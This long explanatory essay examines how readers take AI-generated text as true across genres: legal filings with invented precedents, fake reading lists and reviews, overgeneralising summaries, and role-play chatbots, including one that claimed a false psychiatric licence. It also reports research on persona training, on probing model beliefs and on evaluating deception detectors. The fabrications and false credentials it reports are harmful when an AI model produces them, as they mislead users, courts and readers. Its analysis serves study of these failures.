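None of these experiments gave people the same generated text in many genres and asked what it committed anyone to. Hartung and colleagues changed the label but measured absorption. Kneer measured what people will accept from a speaker, but used single spoken sentences. Henestrosa compared authors within one genre, the science article. An experiment would have to vary the genre and ask about belief to find out how far genre determines a text's truth commitment.

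An experiment could use a short generated account of a bridge collapse, written plainly enough to pass as several kinds of text. Researchers would present it to some participants as a news report, and to others as a passage from a memoir, a chapter of a novel, a speech in a debate or a chatbot's answer. They would ask whether the text presents each of four details as true, namely the year, the death toll, a witness's exact words and the colour of the river. They would then ask how wrong each detail could be before the reader had a right to complain, and who would have to correct it. These questions correspond to scope, strictness and answerability, and the answers could show whether the three vary independently.

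Half of the participants would also learn that a program had written the account. If the Graz result is right, they should tolerate less error in the chatbot's answer than in the same words from a person. Their reaction to the novel is harder to predict, because an invented death toll in a novel isn't a mistake. The memoir is harder still, because readers might stop believing that anyone had stood on the riverbank, or they might assume that a real survivor had supplied the memories and the program had only written them up.

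In such an experiment, an account plain enough to fit five genres would be a poor example of most of them, and participants might notice that the version labelled a novel doesn't read like one. Researchers could add a few features typical of the genre to each version, but then they would no longer be testing identical texts. They would also need participants from more places. Hartung's readers were Dutch, with an average age of 51, and many came from libraries and reading organisations. Kneer warns that even matching results from the United States, Germany and Japan don't establish a universal norm, and suggests testing small-scale societies, where people may have quite different ideas about a speaker's obligations to a listener.

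## Documents whose form vouches for sources

A newspaper article about a bridge collapse says that a year earlier "engineers found a 4.3-centimetre crack in the east pier", and links those words to the county's inspection report. Readers learn that there was a crack, but they also assume that the inspection report exists, that it mentions the crack, and that somebody measured the crack to the nearest millimetre. If the article quotes a witness, they assume that she said those words, and if it has a byline, they assume that the named reporter did some reporting. All of these assumptions could be false even if the crack was real.

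Direct answers, summaries, encyclopedia entries, news reports, research abstracts and legal filings depend heavily on features like these. They also have the widest scope of commitment, because readers take nearly every statement in them as true, including some that are only implied.

A citation commits a text to the claims that a source exists and that it supports the point. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that a recent change to one US state's court rules requires roughly the same of filings, which must verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Quotation marks add the claim that somebody used these exact words, which is stricter than the claim a paraphrase makes. Readers learn from a byline who did the reporting and whom to blame. A decimal place implies a measurement, so "4.3 centimetres" commits a writer to more than "about 4 centimetres"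 does.

Readers have had good reason to rely on these features. A writer who cites a report makes a lie easier to expose, so even readers who never open the report benefit from the chance that someone else will. A model has no reputation to protect in this way, and it can add a report number as easily as leave one out. Reynolds predicted that training would preserve such details less well than the general pattern of a text.

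Many readers don't check a text's sources. Choi, Bak and colleagues' *College Students’ Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks* uses a model of credibility in which readers who are motivated and able examine the facts in an answer, while the rest rely on surface cues such as its length or its references. The researchers interviewed 25 American students in the spring of 2023 and found that they used cues including the answer's tone and the version of the tool. *New sources of inaccuracy* likewise suggests that an authoritative style may invite trust or shallow processing. For readers who rely on such cues, a list of references adds credibility even if none of the references leads to a real source.

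### Books that nobody wrote

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. The invented books included *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly a thriller by Andy Weir. Both novelists are real, and the plots were plausible for them. The list came in a supplement from the syndicator King Features, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran it too. The freelancer who wrote the list admitted to the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the results. King Features stopped working with him, and the *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition.

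Anyone who recommends a book implies that it exists, and probably that somebody has read it. Nobody can refute the claim that a novel is perfect for the beach, but the title, often given in the same sentence, has to be real. The real authors' names made the list's invented titles more believable, as Lejeune would have expected, and so did the five genuine books, among them Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*. The list had no byline, and readers relied on the name of the newspaper, although its newsroom hadn't written any of it.

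Similarly, an encyclopedia entry on a disease implies that the disease exists. The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström invented a disease called "Bixonomania", expecting to do little more than demonstrate AI's shortcomings. According to SEE Check, it began appearing in chatbots' answers. An entry could therefore cite a page that exists and describes Bixonomania, and readers would still be wrong to believe the disease is real. This is why encyclopedias usually rely on sources that their editors have judged reliable.

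### Precedents that no court decided

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show a judge what the law is. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," which Hicks (2026) quotes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It listed an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer.

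The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, and thinks the total is not that large, all things considered. He is probably right about the models, since more lawyers are using AI while the number of cases falls. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. Charlotin also warns in his description of the database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that it doesn't cover every fake citation.

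The count also depends on how hard people look for errors. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the cases in a brief, while nobody is paid to check the references in most office memos. The problem may be best documented in courts partly because checking is best there. Social Science Space reports that invented citations were the most frequent type of error up to December 2025, followed by others such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Invented citations are also easier to find than misrepresented precedents, because anyone can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the point.

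*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows the difference. The plaintiffs' lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief, and in January 2026 the other side pointed out fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. He filed a corrected brief the next day. The judge, Will (2026), found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the lawyer had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false account of the law. The corrected brief still attributed the substance of the invented quotations to the courts, though no longer as their exact words.

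It cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not state that principle.

Will also explained in the 1 July order that, under the court's rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Most of Kneer's participants held ordinary speakers to a similar standard, accepting that they could be wrong if they had good grounds. Will wrote that the signer can't delegate the inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

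Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the court later ordered the lawyer, who had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. The court spared the firm, which required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer's clients had already won the fee dispute, so a filing's sourcing can be less reliable than its form implies even when the side that filed it is right.

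Tools that search real documents before answering should be better at avoiding invented sources than at ensuring that a real source supports the point. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Current tools may do better, but finding a real case doesn't guarantee that the model will describe it correctly.

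### Abstracts for readers outside the field

A research abstract consists almost entirely of short sentences that imply a great deal of work, such as "We followed 212 patients for six months." It leaves out the data and most of the method that readers would need to check them.

In *Synthetic Genres*, Mehlenbacher, Balbon and Mehlenbacher (2025) studied two sets of abstracts they had generated with AI. One set was about the study of genre, their own field, and the other was about polarised topics that attract misinformation. They use the term "synthetic genres" for writing like this, which a model shapes from the recurring patterns of earlier texts.

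The researchers used GPT-3 and the newly launched ChatGPT in 2022, as one of them recalls in the University of Waterloo's *New Article* (2024). They wanted to know whether the output had enough of an abstract's typical features to convince non-specialists, and whether someone could use it to create scientific misinformation.

Non-specialists can be fooled because they know the genre better than the subject. Someone who has read a few abstracts can recognise the sequence of problem, method and result. A specialist might also notice that the method couldn't produce the result, or that nobody in the field has heard of the trial. Without that knowledge, a reader can judge by little except the form, which is what a model reproduces best. The study examined texts from early models, so it gives reason for concern but doesn't show how many readers such texts would fool today.

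The Waterloo account mentions hedging as one of the norms revealed by studying scientific genres. When a scientist writes that a drug "may" help, readers assume that somebody weighed the evidence and found it incomplete. A model can write "may" because abstracts often include it. The hedged sentence is safer because it claims less about the drug, but it also implies a judgement that perhaps nobody made.

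### Summaries that overstate

Anyone who presents a text as a summary is claiming that everything in it comes from the original. In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over an appeal against a murder conviction. His brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that he had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials and presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The summary departed from the trial record he had supplied.

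A summary can also mislead without any invented facts. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced heart attacks among the patients in one trial, and the summary says that the drug reduces heart attacks. The trial result is real, but the summary makes a claim about patients in general. Linguists call such sentences *generics*, statements about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most".

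In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The models tested are now well over a year old, but the newer ones among them tended to do worse than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume that later models have fixed the problem.

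Whether this misleads anyone depends on how people read generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

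Overall, generics seemed to apply more widely than the other versions, by about a third of a point. Laypeople read them more broadly than expert psychologists did, by 0.32 points, and more broadly than biomedical researchers did, by 0.48. The two models gave broader readings than laypeople, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. The models also rated the generics as more credible. A scientist may therefore write a generic expecting colleagues to read it narrowly, and a model may repeat it to laypeople who read it more broadly.

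Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, on the grounds that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts, while DeepSeek's answers mostly matched the participants'. A model's survey answers don't show how it would write a summary, and the researchers offer them only as a clue to why generics are so common in generated summaries. The human ratings suggest that a summariser can keep the past tense without losing readers' trust. Participants found past-tense conclusions slightly *more* credible than generics, though they were slightly less inclined to read more about them, share them or use them.

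Verb tense can therefore convey a claim, as a decimal place can. A fact-checker who looked only for invented drugs, numbers and authors would miss that claim. If a truth commitment is what readers may reasonably expect, a summary written for the public should also be judged by the broad reading the public gives it, even if specialists would read it more narrowly.

### From an answer to a record

People copy direct answers into documents that have bylines, signatures and citations. The answers often have no byline or signature, and may have no citation until someone asks for one.

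In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on the prosecution of a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. A senior prosecutor had decided to continue the case, and her written record referred three times to a nonexistent judgment called *R v J*, giving a year, a court and a case number. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error had not changed the outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). *The Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. The prosecution service had already put at least one other fictitious authority before the High Court, as Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

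The study *When AI outputs become documents* (August 2026) describes how generated text gains this kind of standing. Such text has no identifiable author or stable origin, and nobody has vouched for it. In the study's account, people supply what is missing by deciding where the text begins and ends, giving it a recognisable form, and naming someone as responsible. The prosecution record fits this description well. If *The Guardian* is right, somebody took a case name from a search result and cited it as an authority in an official record, which put a prosecutor's name behind it.

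The study rests on one long dialogue with ChatGPT, so it can't show how common the process is, but its practical proposal doesn't depend on how common it is. Laws and policies on AI often require human oversight. The study proposes treating that requirement as a documentation threshold that a text must meet before anyone can cite it or hold someone accountable for it. For a prosecution record, a sensible threshold would be to attach the judgment to every case entered.

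### What a guessing rate leaves out

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

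The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. It measures false answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, but is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to five of the other ten. Its rate is 50%. Another model answers only 40 correctly and gives false answers to six of the other 60. Its rate is 10%, although it gave one more false answer than the first model.

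The guessing rate measures how a model answers questions when "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. Many genres have no natural place for that reply. A legal brief needs an authority after each point, and a reading list of fifteen books needs fifteen titles. A model that would decline to say which court had decided something might still supply a case name when drafting a brief. A low guessing rate is encouraging, but a lawyer can't infer from it how often this happens.

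A test of facts can also pass texts whose form misleads. A text can give the right year for a bridge collapse but cite a report that doesn't exist. The false account of *Perconti* involved a real case, and a summary can change "reduced" to "reduces" without getting any fact about the trial wrong. To measure these failures, examiners would have to ask models for whole documents, then open every source and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

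The table lists what readers can ordinarily expect from each genre and the failure to look for first when a model wrote the text.

| Genre | Scope | Strictness | Usual backing | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Every factual statement in the reply | Tight on the point asked about, looser on asides | Knowledge of the subject, or a search | A guess in the same tone as a known fact |
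| Summary | That the original contains each point, stated as strongly | Loose on wording and omissions, tight on how far a finding extends | The original text | A finding broader than the one in the original |
| Encyclopedia entry | Nearly every statement, and the existence of the subject | Tight on names and dates | Published sources that editors consider reliable | An exact date or name with nothing behind it |
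| News report | Events, figures and quotations, and that someone reported them | Very tight on quoted words, looser on early death tolls | Witnesses, documents and a reporter's checks | An invented book, expert or quotation |
| Research abstract | That the study took place, with this method and result | Very tight on numbers and on how certain the result is | Data and a full paper | A plausible study that nobody carried out |
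| Legal filing | That each authority exists and supports the point; the facts of the case | Very tight on citations and quotations, though the argument may be one-sided | Court records and the signer's own inquiry | An invented precedent, or a real one that doesn't support the point |

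## First-person speech and role-play

Hotel reviews, testimonials, memoirs and advice that begins "As a parent, I found" all rest on the writer's own experience, such as a night spent in the hotel. Readers mostly have to take the writer's word for it, whereas a judge who doubts a legal filing can look up the cases it cites.

A model might write, "As a parent, I found that my son slept better once we hung thick curtains." If dark rooms do help small children sleep, the model could have learned this from thousands of parents' posts, and could truthfully write that many parents recommend thick curtains. The first-person sentence adds the claims that the speaker has a son, that somebody hung curtains in his room, and that he then slept better. If no parent had any part in the sentence, those claims are false even if the advice is good. A fact-checker who looked only into whether curtains help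 children sleep would miss this.

The invented experience matters because readers use other people's experiences as evidence. When ten parents try thick curtains, they run ten small tests. If a model trained on those parents' posts then writes ten similar paragraphs, they look like ten more tests even though no new tests took place.

The claims made in these genres therefore include that the writer exists, had the experience, and describes roughly how it went. Under Lejeune's pact, an autobiography must meet much the same conditions. A ghostwriter or a model can help with the wording without breaking the pact, as long as the named author led the life described.

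### Reviews on request

In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing service. The service offered 43 kinds of text, including "Testimonial & Review". The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The service returned a review that began "As a dog owner, I am thrilled with this product" and praised the dog's shinier coat. For a request that mentioned a roof inspection and a roofing company, it produced a review narrated by "a roofer by trade" who had used the company for over two years. The user had not mentioned owning a dog or working as a roofer.

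According to the FTC, 24 of the service's subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, far more than one person could base on their own moves.

Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. On 22 December 2025 the agency, now under a chairman who had voted against the original case, withdrew the ban in an *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The FTC reasoned that the complaint had never alleged that anyone published a false review, that customers could use the output as an editable first draft, and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation. The order quotes the chairman's earlier objection that the theory behind the case would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

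The pencil comparison is weak, because a person who fakes a review in pencil has to invent the dog themselves. The point about first drafts is better, because someone who has washed a dog with the shampoo can delete the claim about a shinier coat if the coat looks the same as before. The FTC changed its position on whether the toolmaker should be responsible for the reviews, but it never suggested that a business could honestly publish a review from a dog owner who didn't exist.

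A separate regulation that remains in force, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), covers that case. It forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. On the day it dropped the Rytr order, the agency sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies about possible violations. Inside Privacy's *FTC issues warning letters for violations of consumer reviews rule* describes the letters as the first public enforcement of the rule.

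FTC staff explain in guidance for businesses that the rule protects a reviewer's "experience" and not merely an "opinion". A paid influencer who praises a shampoo without ever using it can violate the rule, but a reviewer who praises it while secretly disliking it does not. Ordinary readers treat reviews in much the same way, discounting enthusiasm but assuming the reviewer has used the product. The staff also advise businesses not to supply the text of a testimonial unless they have a reasonable basis for thinking it truthfully describes the person's experience. A generated draft that nobody has checked with the customer would seem to fail that test.

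### Essays about lives that nobody led

In April 2025 the news site Business Insider published two personal essays by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, one about working from home "as a parent" and the other about having a first child at 45. The site removed both in August, within hours of questions from the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*). At least six publications had run Blanchard's work, but Press Gazette could find no record of a journalist with that name.

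Blanchard had aroused suspicion by pitching a different sort of article to Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine Dispatch. It was about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi could find no trace of the town, because it doesn't exist. He asked to see the public records requests Blanchard claimed to have made, and Blanchard replied without addressing the request. "You can't make up a place," Furedi said, but he thought Blanchard could get away with an opinion piece or an essay on mental health.

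His remark explains why personal essays are so easy to fake. An editor can check a map to see whether Gravemont exists, but has no similar reference for whether somebody had a baby at 45. An essay about the writer's own feelings may include no other person to call and no document to request, leaving nothing to check except whether the writer exists.

Business Insider went on to delete at least 34 more essays under 13 bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. Some of the authors contradicted themselves. "Tim Stevensen" had two daughters and a son in one essay and "sons" four months later, according to Roush (2025), in *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays*. Conan Doyle only spoiled the story a little when he moved Watson's wound from one limb to another, but in a personal essay, an inconsistency like Stevensen's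 is evidence that the children don't exist. In a memo published by Roush (2025), in *Business Insider EIC*, the site's editor in chief told staff that the problem was the authors' "identity or veracity" and that no news articles had been affected.

Nobody has proved that a model wrote these essays. The magazine Index on Censorship concluded that its own article by Blanchard "appears to have been written by AI", but a patient human could have invented the same families. The essays are equally false whether a person or a model wrote them. Using a model mainly makes such essays easier to write, since it can invent a plausible story of late motherhood as easily as Rytr's service invented a dog.

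### Three things a character can talk about

An actor can praise a dog shampoo in a commercial without owning a dog. FTC staff say the actor isn't giving a testimonial if the commercial is obviously a fictional dramatization. Role-play with a chatbot also depends on the audience understanding that the speech is fictional. When a user asks a model to play a pirate and it writes "I lost my leg off Tortuga", the sentence isn't a false claim.

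A line of role-play can be about the character's life within the story, the real world, or the system producing the text, and it helps to ask which. If a pirate in a chat explains that sailors get scurvy when they eat too little vitamin C, the claim is about the user's world as well as his own. If he promises that nobody else will read the conversation, or that he will remember it tomorrow, the promise is about the software. A user who has just confided something private may rely on that promise as they would on the privacy settings.

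People playing a game at a table rarely confuse what a player says in character with what the player says as themselves. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, imagine two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, with Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. If Roberta said she had to leave at nine, Callum would understand that she was speaking for herself. He can see her and hear her drop the queen's voice, and he knows she has a train to catch. When a chatbot stops speaking in character, its user sees only more text in the same window.

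#### A tutor who plays Darwin

Suppose a school uses a chatbot that plays Charles Darwin in 1882. If it mentions this morning's walk in the garden, students imagine the walk, but they expect its explanation of natural selection to teach them some biology. An answer about heredity is harder to classify. Darwin wrongly thought that the parts of the body gave off tiny particles, which collected in the reproductive organs and passed on characteristics to the young, and a chatbot playing him faithfully would explain this theory with some pride.

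In a history lesson, a tutor playing Darwin is committed to the claim that Darwin held the theory, and that claim is true. A student revising for a biology exam could reasonably expect the theory itself to be true, and would be misled. The same sentence is therefore accurate in the history lesson but an error in the biology lesson. Giving Darwin a view he never held would be an error in both, because even the history student is there to learn what he thought. The tutor probably isn't claiming that Darwin used these exact words, since students know he didn't type the replies, though some will quote the chatbot in an essay as if he had.

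A student might also ask where a particular remark comes from. An AI playing Darwin in 1882 can't cite a modern edition of his letters in character, so it must step out of the role to give a useful answer.

#### A companion with a medical licence

Users of Character.AI create characters for other people to talk to. One character, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind the site. According to Michigan Public (2026), the state alleges that its investigator told the chatbot about feeling sad and empty, and that the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied, "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a licence in Pennsylvania, and it gave a false licence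 number. The character had roughly 45,500 interactions by mid-April, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School.

The company could say that the description sets a scene, and that users who accept the role of a patient know they are playing. Some surely do, and the years at Imperial College could be just a backstory, like the pirate's leg. The licence number is different because it answers a question about a register that a real state keeps. A credential also affects how people take everything else a speaker says, so a user who believes the licence is real has a reason to believe the advice about medication too.

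The description also brings a real person into the story, because the patient is the user, who may actually be depressed. "This sounds like depression" can therefore be a false statement about the person reading it, whereas a novelist can give an invented patient any illness without misinforming anyone. As with other living people in fiction, the fictional frame does little to stop the statement from being read as a claim about the real person.

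Keeling and Street argue that characters like Emilie may have minds of their own. In their Dungeons & Dragons example, the two players' minds explain everything the queen and the bard do. In a chat, they think, crediting the character itself with beliefs and intentions may be the best way to predict the conversation. On one philosophical view, that would be enough for Emilie to really have them, though she still wouldn't be a psychiatrist.

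The claim to a licence may also be easier to take to court than any harm that followed from it. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a medical practice law that doesn't require the state to show that anyone was injured. By contrast, Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) found that as of 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

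The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, considers Emilie close to the archetypal case of a chatbot that claims to be a professional. It doubts that many future cases will be so blatant, because companies already see the risk and use disclaimers. A companion chatbot can sound like a therapist without mentioning a licence. If it opens each conversation with "What came up for you this week?", a user may well assume the question reflects some training, but an investigator would find no false licence number.

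Companions also talk about their own feelings. "I missed you today" could be a line in a love story or a claim about the software, and users may not have decided which. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that might lead someone to call a chatbot conscious. They range from pretence through imagination and half-belief to delusion, and the person might use the same words in every case. The company may encourage the confusion. Peters notes that the makers of the companion app Replika advertise it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but say elsewhere on their site that it is not a sentient being. Because the advertisement is outside the role-play, it gives users some reason to take "I missed you" as more than a line in a story.

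#### A real question in the middle of a scene

A user might play a feverish sailor while the model plays the ship's surgeon. The surgeon can prescribe rum and leeches without anyone needing a correction. Then the user types, "Hang on, I've just taken my blood pressure tablet twice. Is that dangerous?" The model's answer is now a claim about the world, like any direct answer to a medical question. This is true even if the model keeps the surgeon's voice, because "Aye, ye'll live" would still reassure a real person about a real double dose.

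The user might instead type, "Doctor, my chest has felt tight since this morning." The model can't tell from the words alone whether this is the sailor or the person at the keyboard. Mistaking the sailor's symptom for the user's interrupts a game, but the opposite mistake is much worse, because the model may offer a fictional treatment, such as leeches, for a real heart attack. A user who means the question seriously is entitled to a true answer, even if they forgot to step out of the story first.

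### What happens inside the model

A human actor who plays Darwin still knows about DNA. If models are similar, the tutor's mistakes about heredity are part of a performance, and anyone who asks for the correct biology can still get it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for evidence of this in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

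The study used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each persona, the researchers generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the persona would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Another 120 false statements covered the same topics, but the persona would have rejected them.

To read the activations, Sturgeon and colleagues trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers. They ran 800 true and 800 false statements through the model and fitted the probe to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The probe could then score any new statement on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If playing Darwin changed what the model treats as true, the score for the sentence about the aether should move towards 1.

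Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta. A prompt describing the character was enough to make it answer every question about its identity in character, with little change in the activations. They then tried three kinds of training, each of which alters the model itself:

- *Fine-tuning on in-character answers* used 300 questions per persona, with answers that another model had written in the persona's voice.
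- *Character training* began with a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that fitted the description over its own usual answers, and then practised describing itself as the character.
- *Emergent misalignment* involved no historical persona. It is an effect in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, in this case mainly giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways as well.

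The researchers also wrote false claims as if the model had said them, then challenged the claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the false claims, to see whether the model would reason from them.

| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
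| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning a model on in-character answers seems to make it something like an actor. After this training, falsehoods that the persona's era believed scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for truths that the era also accepted. When challenged, the model usually gave up the false claim, often while keeping the character's voice. The role-play still had some effect, because the model defended these falsehoods more often than ones its persona would have rejected, which it almost never defended.

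After character training, the model defended most of the persona's errors and denied modern facts far more often than it had before. A student who asks a lightly trained Darwin whether he is sure can therefore often get a correction, while a deeply trained one will more often defend the mistake. A company that wants a companion to stay convincingly in character has a commercial reason to choose the deeper training.

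The three shifts are less comparable than they look. The figure of 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, not from the beliefs of a past era, and the percentages beside it cover a wider mix of falsehoods. The figure of 0.124 is also uncertain, because it appears in the paper both as the overall shift and as the gap between the two kinds of false statement at layer 30, one of the model's processing stages. At layer 56, a later stage, the gap is 0.201. The figure from layer 56 is probably more reliable, since the original probe did no better than chance around layer 30 in a separate check on text in chat format.

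Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may also track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it, and old scientific errors are unusually plausible falsehoods. A statement's score did help predict whether the model would defend it, but only weakly. They ran the persona experiments on two open models, and all the shifts were smaller on the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. The strongest current models may behave differently.

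Models may keep familiar stories separate from fact more easily than new ones. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a list of statements to treat as true, then asked about real facts. Some lists came from well-known fiction, such as a statement that SpongeBob's home, Bikini Bottom, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names, such as a city of Norminsk in a place called Jamoates. The made-up names generally led models to withdraw more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often more than half. The study used lists, not role-play, but its results suggest that a real medical question may be riskier in a world the user has just invented than in a Sherlock Holmes story.

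### When a lie detector finds fiction

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But models acting as the usual helpful assistant have rarely deceived anyone in tests, so researchers often have them role-play in fictional scenarios that encourage deception.

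Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that examples from MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie, show deception. The model may have understood the scenario as an instruction to play a deceptive character, and may not have been trying to make anyone believe anything. A detector that did well on such examples might have learned to recognise fiction-writing, and might then miss a model that really was deceiving its developers.

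Ignoring motives and looking only for statements that the model itself represents as false doesn't solve the problem. In the results from Sturgeon and colleagues, lightly trained personas made such statements whenever they endorsed the aether, so a detector would flag every history lesson that used them. It might also have flagged Emilie's licence number, where a warning would have been useful. The two cases differ in whether the user could reasonably take the statement as true, and a detector can't determine that from the activations alone. It would also need information about what the user had asked for and how the product was described.

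A fictional prompt does not make a model's conduct harmless. If a model playing a crooked trader has access to a real brokerage account, its trades will be real.

### Asserting and reading aloud

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the speaker takes back in the second half what the first half conveyed. But a person who reads the first half from a card, or an actor who speaks it as a line, hasn't asserted it and can add the second half without absurdity.

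Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models detect the difference. They described a woman named Robin who sincerely says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked the models whether this makes sense. Like people, the models as a group accepted such sentences less often than coherent ones but more often than flat contradictions. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin then says the same words as before.

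Reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step first, and by 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting made much less difference when Robin said, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet. So most of the models took account of whether Robin was asserting the words or only reading them, and the increase wasn't just due to greater tolerance of odd sentences in classrooms.

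They may have done this by recalling a rule, since several models mentioned Moore by name in most of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what Robin would say in various situations, and then asked them to infer her situation from what she said. The two sets of answers often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. The models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, following her belief rather than her evidence. Kneer's participants mostly rejected claims based on a hunch, so they might have rejected this one too.

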